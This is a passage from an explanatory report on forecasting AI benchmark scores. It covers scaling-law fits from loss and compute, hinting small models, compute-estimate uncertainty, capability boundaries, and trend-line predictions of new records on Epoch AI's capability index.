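*Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, found in a simulation that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extrapolate to larger amounts of compute. Those intervals assume that the scaling-law formula is correct and that errors are normally distributed. A forecaster who relies on them will use too small a σ and count some ordinary misses as surprises.

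### From loss to benchmark scores

For programming problems, OpenAI skipped the loss step and fitted a power law directly to pass rates, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed:

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a·C^(−b)

As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate rises towards 100%. The formula is undefined for a pass rate of zero, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It then registered predictions before GPT-4 finished training, based on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

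The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reported that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. This was a real forecast across a large gap in compute. But it covered only problems that small models could already sometimes solve, and it did not predict GPT-4's overall HumanEval score of 67%, which includes the hardest problems.

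The same report describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time instead of by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 did very well, so extending the earlier trend would have greatly underestimated its score.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested the full two-step method in public. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. For the second step they used an exponential curve linking loss to the average error rate on 17 benchmarks:

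error rate = ε − b·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the highest error rate the curve allows, and b and γ set how the error rate falls as the loss improves. The researchers then predicted the error rate of a model that needed 20 times the compute they had used for the models in the fit. The table gives relative errors, so if the true error rate is 50%, a forecast that is off by 10% is either 45% or 55%.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
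|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The average was far easier to predict than its parts, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Luck probably also contributed to the 0.05% error. The same method missed by 3.6% on a smaller model trained on much more text. When Gadre and colleagues removed the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, from the fit of the second curve, the 0.05% error rose to 10.64%. The models for the second step used about 11 times as much compute as those for the loss forecast, because the curve needs models good enough to show how scores change with loss.

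The choice of tasks also made prediction easier. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points or more above chance. Their result therefore concerns average performance on tasks that small models can already do to some extent.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI tried to predict accuracy on individual benchmarks in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They used task loss instead of general pretraining loss. Task loss measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to one benchmark's questions. They first predicted task loss from model size and the amount of training data, then predicted accuracy from task loss. Their targets were models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and training the ladder of smaller models took about 1% as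 much compute as training the targets.

On four benchmarks, the forecasts for both models were within two percentage points of the actual scores. On four others, they missed by an average of 6.9 points, and scores on these benchmarks tended to fluctuate more during training.

The forecasts succeeded when the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer, but failed when they listed the answers as A, B, C and D and had the model pick a letter. Small models often guess at the letter even when they know something about the subject, so their scores are of little use for predicting how larger models will do.

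### Why single benchmarks are hard to predict

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option 4% probability and the most likely wrong option 3%, with the rest spread over other possible text, so it chooses correctly. A larger model gives the same two options 8% and 9%. The correct answer's probability is twice as high, as a scaling law might have predicted, but the larger model chooses the wrong option.

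Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect on five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' training compute and their scores. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the probability a model gave to the correct answer. That share of questions fell to about 40% when the score was the correct answer's portion of the probability given to the listed options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

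This limits the earlier finding by Schaeffer and two of the same co-authors that many sudden jumps disappear under a smoother scoring rule. The 2024 study also tried the Brier score, a smooth measure of how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The Brier score did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the wrong options. A forecaster would have to predict how probability moves among the wrong options as models grow, which Schaeffer and colleagues think may be possible.

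Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 benchmarks from which Gadre and colleagues had selected theirs. Scores improved smoothly enough for a simple curve to describe them on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat before jumping.

Experimental setup can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten benchmarks that another team had also used, and the trends clearly differed on three. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. The two studies used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of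 loss.

The 39% figure describes one set of fairly small models, and some of the benchmarks were too hard for them, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. A benchmark that shows no trend among small models may show one among larger models. Still, a developer should check for a regular trend on each benchmark before relying on a forecast. A study that reports only the benchmarks with regular trends will make the method look better than it is.

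More flexible curves can reduce the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its scores earlier in training and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 benchmarks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a logistic curve. The method works only if the early scores contain some information. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that researchers had not tried the earlier methods on hard reasoning benchmarks, such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, where small models may solve almost nothing.

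### Giving small models hints

Scores near zero make the second curve very uncertain. Suppose the developer in the invented example had scores only for the two smallest models, on a test of 200 problems, and the larger of them solved 12. The second curve would give a forecast of 76% for the large model if the smallest one solved one problem, and 36% if it solved three. A difference of two correct answers, which could easily be chance, changes the forecast by 40 percentage points.

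In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, proposed a way to get more information from weak models. They make each problem easier by giving the model part of a solution, and they vary the amount of help, H, from none upwards. They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a worked solution.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden.
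- Logit mixing lets a stronger model influence each token as the weaker model writes its answer.

Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help had much the same effect as extra compute. Apart from a fitted floor and ceiling, the researchers' formula is a straight line in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₁·log₁₀(C) + β₂·H + β₃

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 2 units of log-odds and a complete hint adds 6. Half a hint then adds 3 units, about as much as using 30 times the compute. A small model's score with half a hint gives some indication of how a model trained with 30 times the compute would do without one. The researchers fit the formula to the small models' results at every level of help, then set H to zero to forecast the large model's score on the original test.

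They compared this with an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models' scores without hints. The tests included GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and AIME (a competition for strong high-school students).

| Forecast | Actual score | Error with hints (points) | Error without hints (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median over all model families and benchmarks | – | 4.3 | 21 |
| Largest Delphi model on GSM8K | 25.9% | under 3 | 13 |
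| Largest Qwen2.5 model on AIME | 12% | 3.0 | 88.2 |

The Delphi forecast used models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute. Adding models with up to a tenth of the target's compute reduced the ordinary curve's error only from 13 points to 12. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model family, both methods used only the two smallest models. Those models scored so close to zero that the ordinary curve could take almost any shape, and it predicted nearly 100%.

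These are large improvements, but the comparison favours hints because the main results leave out cases in which every model scored above zero, where an ordinary curve would have had more usable scores to fit. Van Adrichem and colleagues used five families of models, and only Delphi was a ladder trained with one recipe. Delphi's forecasts also depended on repeated training runs. The average error on GSM8K was 3.3 points with several runs at most levels of compute, but 10.2 points with only the original runs, mostly one per level.

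On Delphi, masking and truncation each missed substantially in long extrapolations, one too low and the other too high. Much of their combined accuracy therefore came from averaging the two. The forecast within 3 points used logit mixing, which needs a suitable stronger model that splits text into tokens the same way. All three kinds of hint, as the researchers used them, also require worked solutions, which may be hard to obtain for problems at the limit of what the best models can do. GSM8K is far from that limit, since GPT-4 scored 92% on it in 2023.

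### Post-training, new recipes and outside forecasters

Results from smaller pretrained models can't predict what post-training will add to a large one. Gadre and colleagues left post-training out of their study. Leaving it out would have mattered little for predicting GPT-4's exam results, because OpenAI found that the model did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. It matters much more for reasoning models, which get a large part of their ability from post-training.

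A developer can extend the method by post-training every small model in the same way as the large one. The Qwen and Gemma models in the hinting study had all been post-trained, and forecasts across sizes still worked fairly well. But the forecast applies only if the large model gets the same post-training, because the small models provide no information about the effect of a new kind of reinforcement learning, or of far more reinforcement learning than they received.

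New training data cause a similar problem. Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. When the data change, models with the same loss can score differently, and the developer has to refit the second curve.

A developer can use this limitation to measure how much a new recipe contributed. Suppose the old recipe's ladder predicts 67%, the new recipe's ladder predicts 78%, and the large model scores 79%. The residual is 12 points against the old ladder and 1 point against the new one. About 11 points therefore came from the new recipe, and the developer could have predicted them after training the second set of small models.

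Outsiders usually can't make this calculation for the leading commercial models, because developers keep both their training recipes and the small models trained with them private. Outsiders could still judge a developer's forecasts if it published them before the results. In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Without such forecasts, outsiders have to compare models from different developers, whose recipes differ in ways that training compute does not capture.

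## Predicting a model from the training compute of other models

An outsider who cannot train a ladder of small models can use other developers' published models instead. The forecaster collects models with scores on the same benchmark, estimates the training compute of each, and fits a curve to the scores. The prediction for a new model is the height of the curve at that model's compute. The usual choice is again an S-curve:

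ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·log₁₀(C)

C is training compute, and b is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a line of this kind to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, b was 0.79 after they adjusted for each model's developer and release period. With that slope, a model that would score 50% should score 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times.

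### How well outsiders know the compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main ways to work out a model's training compute when the developer has not published it. One is to count operations:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Google's PaLM, for example, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The other way is to estimate compute from the hardware. OpenAI trained iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, for about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak speed, and at 30% the total is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

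Both calculations need details that developers often withhold, so Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three confidence labels, each of which represents a 90% interval. The last column below shows how each interval affects a forecast of 50%, using the slope of 0.79 and assuming everything else about the curve is known exactly.

| Label | Compute could be off by a factor of | Range around a forecast of 50% |
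|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 41–59% |
| Likely | 10 | 31–69% |
| Speculative | 31 | 24–76% |

Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a model whose training compute estimate is speculative. For such a model, uncertainty about compute alone can make the prediction interval so wide that hardly any score would be surprising.

Errors in the compute estimates also distort the curve. Random errors spread the models out along the compute axis without changing their scores. This flattens the fitted line, so predictions for larger models are too low. Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores when other information is scarce. It advises leaving these estimates out of any study of compute and benchmarks, because a curve fitted to them would predict scores partly from those same scores.

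### Early forecasts and their errors

Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, made an early forecast from the eight sizes of GPT-3. Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss and used a scaling law to convert loss into compute. Plotting scores against model size would have understated the benefit of scale, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more text than the small ones needed for their size. The benchmarks fell into 11 categories, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension. Finnveden rescaled each so that 0 was guessing and 1 was an estimate of the best possible score, then fitted straight lines and S-curves. Finnveden forecast that near-perfect scores would require at least a thousandfold increase in compute.

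PaLM was a real test of the curves in April 2022, because Finnveden had fitted them to GPT-3 alone. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), the average over all categories was right on trend, as were common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, came out above trend, while question answering, sentence completion and Winograd problems (working out what a pronoun refers to) came out below. The average depends on how much weight each category gets, so its agreement with the trend is less impressive than it looks. Two years of better training methods should also have lifted PaLM above a curve fitted to GPT-3. After allowing for that, Finnveden thought PaLM looked somewhat below trend.

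Finnveden (2023) repeated the check with PaLM-2 and GPT-4, adding PaLM to the data used to fit the curves. Google had not published PaLM-2's size, so its compute was estimated from a press leak, plausibly between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. PaLM-2 was slightly better than the trend if its compute was at the low end of that range, and slightly worse if it was at the high end. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the forecast on ARC-Challenge, matched it on one other benchmark and fell short on two, and its average was again on trend.

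Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) measured the errors more systematically. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Some models had trained on too little or too much text for their size, so the study replaced actual compute with scaled compute, the amount an ideally balanced model would need to reach the same loss. It then backtested S-curves by fitting them to the weaker models' scores and predicting the stronger models' scores.

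On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, predictions for up to a tenfold increase in compute had an average error of 6 percentage points. The error grew as the predictions extrapolated further. The curves also required results from some models that had already begun to improve. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors under 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, especially among multiple-choice tasks. The curves still did clearly better than a simple baseline that predicted each task's average.

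### From compute to a few abilities

One reason for large errors on single tasks is that developers get different amounts of ability from the same compute. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of the scores that capture most of the differences between models. One combination, close to a general average, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

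Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slopes differed greatly between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised general ability by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in its older OPT family. A single curve through both families would have the wrong slope for each.

Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted scores on new tasks from the three abilities rather than directly from compute. They tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, using curves fitted to weaker models to predict the scores of stronger ones. The table gives the typical error, measured as root mean squared error.

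| Task | Error using compute (points) | Error using abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The errors from compute show how badly the outsider's method can do on a single task. Predictions from abilities had errors roughly 30% to 55% as large. The researchers registered their formulas in May 2024. In September they checked them against 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and found that the predictions extrapolated accurately. They also predicted how well GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 would do on AgentBench, a test of multi-step tasks, with a typical error of only 1.5 points. Luck may have helped there, since only two models were held out.

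This method cannot forecast a model that does not yet exist, because it needs the model's scores on the standard benchmarks. It is more useful for dividing a residual once the result is known. Suppose compute predicts a score of 50%, the model's abilities on other benchmarks imply 62%, and the actual score is 65%. Of the 15-point residual, 12 points come from the model being better in general than its compute implied, and 3 are specific to the benchmark.

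A forecaster also needs a prediction interval. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to get one by simulation. Each of many runs draws one plausible set of values for the curve and for the characteristics of the model's family, then simulates a score. The middle 95% of the scores form the 95% interval. An interval from the curve alone would be too narrow, because a new family may gain much more or less ability than usual from the same compute.

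### What compute leaves out

Mertens and colleagues estimated the sources of variation in MMLU-Pro scores (in log-odds) across all 809 models. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation, lasting differences between developers for about 14%, and progress shared by the whole field for a smaller part. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models.

That last part is large even within one company. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times the compute. At a slope of 0.79, a factor of 41 corresponds to 1.27 units of log-odds, roughly the difference between scores of 35% and 65%. So even when a model's developer and training compute are known, its score could still fall within a wide range.

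Compute explained much more of the progress in the highest scores. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best MMLU-Pro score in the data rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, after correction for guessing. The regression divides the rise as follows:

| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between Meta and OpenAI | +0.3 |
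| Specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Adding only the compute term to Llama 2's score gives a prediction of about 89% for GPT-4.5, so the residual is −4 points. Including the next two terms raises the prediction to about 95% and more than doubles the size of the residual. The compute-only prediction was closer because it left out two improvements that happened to offset a weakness of GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 was among the models in the fit, so neither prediction is a true forecast. Its compute is also an outsider's estimate, and if that estimate were ten times too high, most of the apparent weakness would disappear.

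Compute has also grown as methods have improved, so their effects are hard to separate. A curve fitted to models from several years without adjusting for release date attributes the gains from both to compute. Its predictions can be accurate as long as compute and methods keep advancing in the same proportion. They will be too high for a developer who uses more compute with old methods, and too low when methods improve faster than usual.

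An experiment from September 2026 directly measured the effect of better methods at a very small scale. The researchers chose one published model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of design and text, with at most 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as using 12 times the compute. Switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design had the same effect as using 3.7 times the compute.

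When the researchers made both changes at once, efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, well below 44, the product of the two separate gains. At the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79, a factor of 15 would raise a score from 50% to about 72%, so a forecast for 2025 based on a 2019 curve would have been about 22 points too low. This is only a rough estimate, because the slope comes from a different benchmark and mostly larger models.

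The gap is probably larger for leading models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that some improvements help large models far more than small ones. It estimates that efficiency has improved by a factor of tens of thousands for developers using the most compute, and by much less for developers of small models. The balance between data and design may also differ. Many design changes matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that tests on tiny models can't detect. Carefully filtered text may help small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor material.

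The September experiment also covered only pretraining. Mertens and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because they had no data on the compute those models use to produce an answer. So neither study can show how far off a compute curve's predictions are for reasoning models, which now set most records.

### A boundary for the best models

Post-training also makes an average curve less useful because variants of one base model have the same pretraining compute but can score very differently. Public leaderboards include thousands of these variants, post-trained from the same few base models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a capability boundary, which is the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute. Only 2% of models with that much compute should score higher.

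They preferred this to the highest score because a maximum tends to rise as more people submit models, even if the models are no better. It can also depend on one suspicious result. One variant of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next-best variant scored 36%.

The boundary is an S-curve with an adjustable floor and ceiling. Ordinary fitting methods would draw it through the middle of the data, so Zhang and colleagues used the pinball loss, which penalises errors in the two directions differently. If e is a model's score minus the boundary, the penalty is

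- 0.98 × e for a model above the boundary;
- 0.02 × |e| for a model below it.

Suppose 2 of 100 models are above the boundary. Raising the boundary by one point reduces the total penalty for those two by 1.96 and increases the total for the other 98 by the same amount, so the best position leaves 2% of models above. If five models were above the boundary, raising it would reduce the total penalty across all 100.

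Zhang and colleagues applied the method to thousands of open models on six benchmarks. They grouped the models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each of the first three periods and tested each boundary on the next period. Calibration error is the difference between 98% and the actual share of models at or below the boundary. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks and three tests, with calibration error in percentage points and pinball loss in thousandths.

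| Shape of the boundary | Calibration error | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat line that ignores compute | 3.60 | 6.23 |
| Separate level for each range of compute | 2.81 | 5.00 |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.41 | 4.92 |
| S-curve | 2.21 | 4.93 |

Compute improved the predictions, and a simple S-curve did about as well as a more flexible one. The calibration error of 2.21 points is measured in shares of models, not benchmark scores. It is less impressive than it sounds, because a useless boundary at a score of 100%, which no model could exceed, would have an error of only 2 points. The pinball loss is better evidence because it penalises a boundary for being needlessly high. The S-curve's pinball loss was 21% lower than the flat line's.

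The tests also stayed within the earlier models' range of compute, so they show how well a boundary holds over time but not how well it extends to a model with more compute than any before it. Many records come from such models, and the tenfold extrapolations in Epoch AI's backtest are more relevant to them.

### When too many models exceed the boundary

If an old boundary still holds, about 2% of new models should exceed it. Among 200 new models, the expected number is 4, with a standard deviation of about 2. If 12 exceed it, coverage has fallen from 98% to 94%, and the chance of a result at least that extreme would be less than one in a thousand if the boundary still held. Any one of the 12 might have looked like an ordinary strong result, but together they suggest that developers have learned to get more from the same compute.

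This makes coverage a measure of surprise for a whole group of models. Unlike the residual of a single record, it does not depend on one model's luck or one company's speciality. However, the calculation assumes that the models are independent. In the first three months of 2025, 185 of the models in the study were variants of one base model, Qwen2.5-14B. If a new base model is unusually good, dozens of its variants may exceed the boundary together, and counting each as a separate surprise would overstate how surprising the group is.

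Coverage in the next period was within 2 points of the intended 98% on four of the six benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MUSR (multi-step reasoning about stories). Too many new models exceeded the boundary on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, most clearly in the earliest test. The same happened to a lesser degree on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

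The two exceptions were also the benchmarks on which post-training raised scores most. On MMLU-Pro, pretrained models were already close to the boundary, so better post-training had less room to raise scores. This is consistent with compute curves being most reliable where scores depend mainly on what a model learned in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues later tested about 2,400 more open models, some released as late as March 2026. Nearly all the best scores were still below the old boundaries, and the main exceptions were again in mathematics. In a separate fit by model size and date, the estimated boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise may reflect more compute, since developers can train a model of the same size on more text.

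The evidence is more limited for closed models from leading developers. The best scores rose clearly with compute on a hard subset of GPQA, but the researchers found no such pattern on MATH Level 5 or a mock version of the AIME competition. An outsider therefore has little basis for using compute to forecast a new model's score on a mathematics benchmark such as FrontierMath, even with a good estimate of that compute.

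## Predicting the next record from the dates of earlier ones

An outsider who can't estimate a model's training compute still knows when earlier models came out, and can predict the record on any future date by extending a line through the earlier records.

### The calculation

1. List the records and their dates, taking all scores from one edition of the benchmark or index.
2. Fix a cut-off date and set aside every later result.
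3. Fit a straight line to the records before the cut-off.
4. Extend the line to the date of the new result, and compute a prediction interval.
5. Split the gain since the last record before the cut-off into an expected part and a residual.

Let xᵢ be the date of record i in days and yᵢ its score, with averages x̄ and ȳ over n records. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, picks the slope b and intercept a that minimise the sum of squared misses:

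b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

a = ȳ − b·x̄

The scatter of the records around the line is

s = √(Σ(yᵢ − a − b·xᵢ)² / (n − 2))

For a new result on date x₀, the prediction is

ŷ = a + b·x₀

Its standard deviation is the square root of the predictive variance given earlier,

σ = s·√(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

and the prediction interval runs from ŷ − t·σ to ŷ + t·σ. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval it is 2.36 with nine records and 2.20 with thirteen.

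The second step is the easiest to cheat on, because someone who has already seen the new score can usually find a cut-off and a starting point that make it look either ordinary or surprising.

### Nine records on Epoch's index

Epoch AI's published table of ECI values as of 1 September 2026 lists 13 records by reasoning models, nine of which came out before the end of 2025. With a cut-off at the end of 2025, the data for the fit are as follows.

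| Model | Release date | Day | ECI | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 0 | 136.64 | −1.3 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 96 | 142.67 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | 144.63 | −0.5 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 216 | 147.06 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 271 | 147.51 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 329 | 150.00 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 390 | 150.29 | −1.6 |
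| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 432 | 153.06 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 455 | 155.07 | +0.8 |

The average day is 265.4 and the average score is 147.44. In the formula for the slope, b, the numerator sums to 6,778 and the denominator to 189,156, so the slope is 0.0358 points a day, or 13.1 points a year, with a 95% interval of 10.8 to 15.3 points a year. The scatter, s, is 1.14 points.

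The table contains four more records, none of which went into the fit.

| Model | Release date | Prediction | 95% interval | Actual | Residual | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.24 | 153.0–159.4 | 156.22 | −0.02 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.24 | 153.9–160.5 | 158.55 | +1.31 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 159.00 | 155.5–162.5 | 161.71 | +2.71 | 1.9 |
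| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 160.68 | 157.0–164.3 | 162.48 | +1.80 | 1.2 |

None of the four is a surprise. Three are above the line, but they aren't three independent pieces of evidence, because an error in the slope pushes every later residual in the same direction.

A fuller backtest refits the line after each record and predicts only the next one. The first fit uses five records to predict GPT-5, the second adds GPT-5 to predict GPT-5 Pro, and so on up to Claude Fable 5, for a total of eight predictions. Their average error is 1.05 points, and all eight results fall inside their 95% intervals. Assuming that the record would not change gives an average error of 1.87 points, so the line removes a little under half of the error. That is useful, though less impressive than a graph of 13 points close to a line would suggest. The test also involves some hindsight, because the index values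 for 2025 draw on benchmark results from 2026.

### A record of 174

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues report that it scored 174, a new high. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week. Hong (2026) says these two models top the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The calculation uses Fable 5.2 because it came first. Using Astra's later release date would raise the prediction by only 0.3 points.

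For 9 November the nine-record line gives 166.2, with a 95% interval of 161.9 to 170.5. The residual is 7.8 points and z is 4.3, so the score is a clear surprise relative to this baseline. The gain since GPT-5.2 Pro splits as follows:

174 − 155.1 = (166.2 − 155.1) + (174 − 166.2)

18.9 = 11.1 + 7.8

So about 11 of the 19 points were expected and about 8 were not. The line rose 11.9 points over those eleven months, but the expected gain is slightly smaller because GPT-5.2 Pro was already 0.8 points above the line.

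The answer changes with the baseline, although each of the four below is reasonable.

| Baseline | Prediction | 95% interval | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 reasoning-model records to December 2025 | 166.2 | 161.9–170.5 | +7.8 |
| 13 reasoning-model records to June 2026 | 167.9 | 164.8–171.0 | +6.1 |
| All 14 records from GPT-4 to December 2025 | 164.9 | 155.4–174.4 | +9.1 |
| Previous record plus the usual rise | 171.6 | 168.7–174.5 | +2.4 |

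The second line uses all the data in the September table. Its slope is 14.2 points a year, steeper than before because the 2026 records were mostly above the old line. Of the 11.5 points gained since Claude Fable 5, the trend accounts for 5.4, leaving 6.1 unexplained.

The third line is fitted to reasoning models and older ones together. It has the largest residual of the four, but 174 is still just inside its interval. Progress was slow before September 2024 and fast afterwards, so a single line fits both periods badly. The scatter triples to 3.5 points, and the interval becomes so wide that almost any result would fall inside it. Epoch AI's decision to start a new line with o1-mini is sensible, but much of the apparent precision of the first two baselines depends on it.

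The last baseline starts from the previous record instead of from the line. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's, was 169 in November. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published its results for that model on 3 September in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), 67 days before Fable 5.2. At 14.2 points a year, the record should have risen by 2.6 points in that time, but it rose by 5. In the same eight-record backtest, predictions made this way typically miss by 1.3 points, so an excess of 2.4 is large but not a surprise.

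### How much of the surplus came from revised scores

All four residuals have the weakness of comparing the 174, which comes from the November edition of the index, with lines that come from the September edition. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra's value was 166 in September. By November the same model's value was 169. The nine-record line's interval for that date was 159.8 to 167.8, so Astra was inside it at 166 but would have been a surprise at 169.

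Astra's two values make it possible to divide up the 6.1 points by which Fable 5.2 exceeded the 13-record line:

- 0.7 points were already there in September, when Astra scored 166 and the line stood at 165.3;
- 3.0 points came from the revision of Astra's score;
- 2.4 points came from Fable 5.2 improving on Astra by more than the trend.

Published values are whole numbers, so the revision could have been between two and four points. Even so, about half of the surplus appeared without a new model.

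The interpretation depends on why Astra's value rose. Epoch AI gives a model a value once it has four benchmark results, so a first estimate can rest on little data, and Astra may have been better than it first looked. In that case the surplus is real, and some of it should be credited to September. Alternatively, the whole top of the scale may have stretched. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in both editions, and Astra's lead over it grew from 16 points to 19. If every lead over GPT-5 grew in that proportion, Fable 5.2's 174 would correspond to about 170.2 in September's units. The residual would then be 4.0 against the nine-record line and 2.3 against the 13-record line, and the score would be inside both intervals.

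The first explanation has more support. Bogaart and colleagues report that the November change of method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Ordinary updates move scores by a similar amount. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 153.06 in the September table. Subtracting one point from Fable 5.2's score would still leave a residual of 6.8 against the nine-record line. A firm answer requires refitting the line to the November values for all the earlier records.

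Other indices have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in September. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which it described as on par with a model that scored 57, so GPT-6.2 Astra's score must have been about 62. Subtracting the September score from that gives a gain of about one point instead of five.

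### Why the intervals are too narrow

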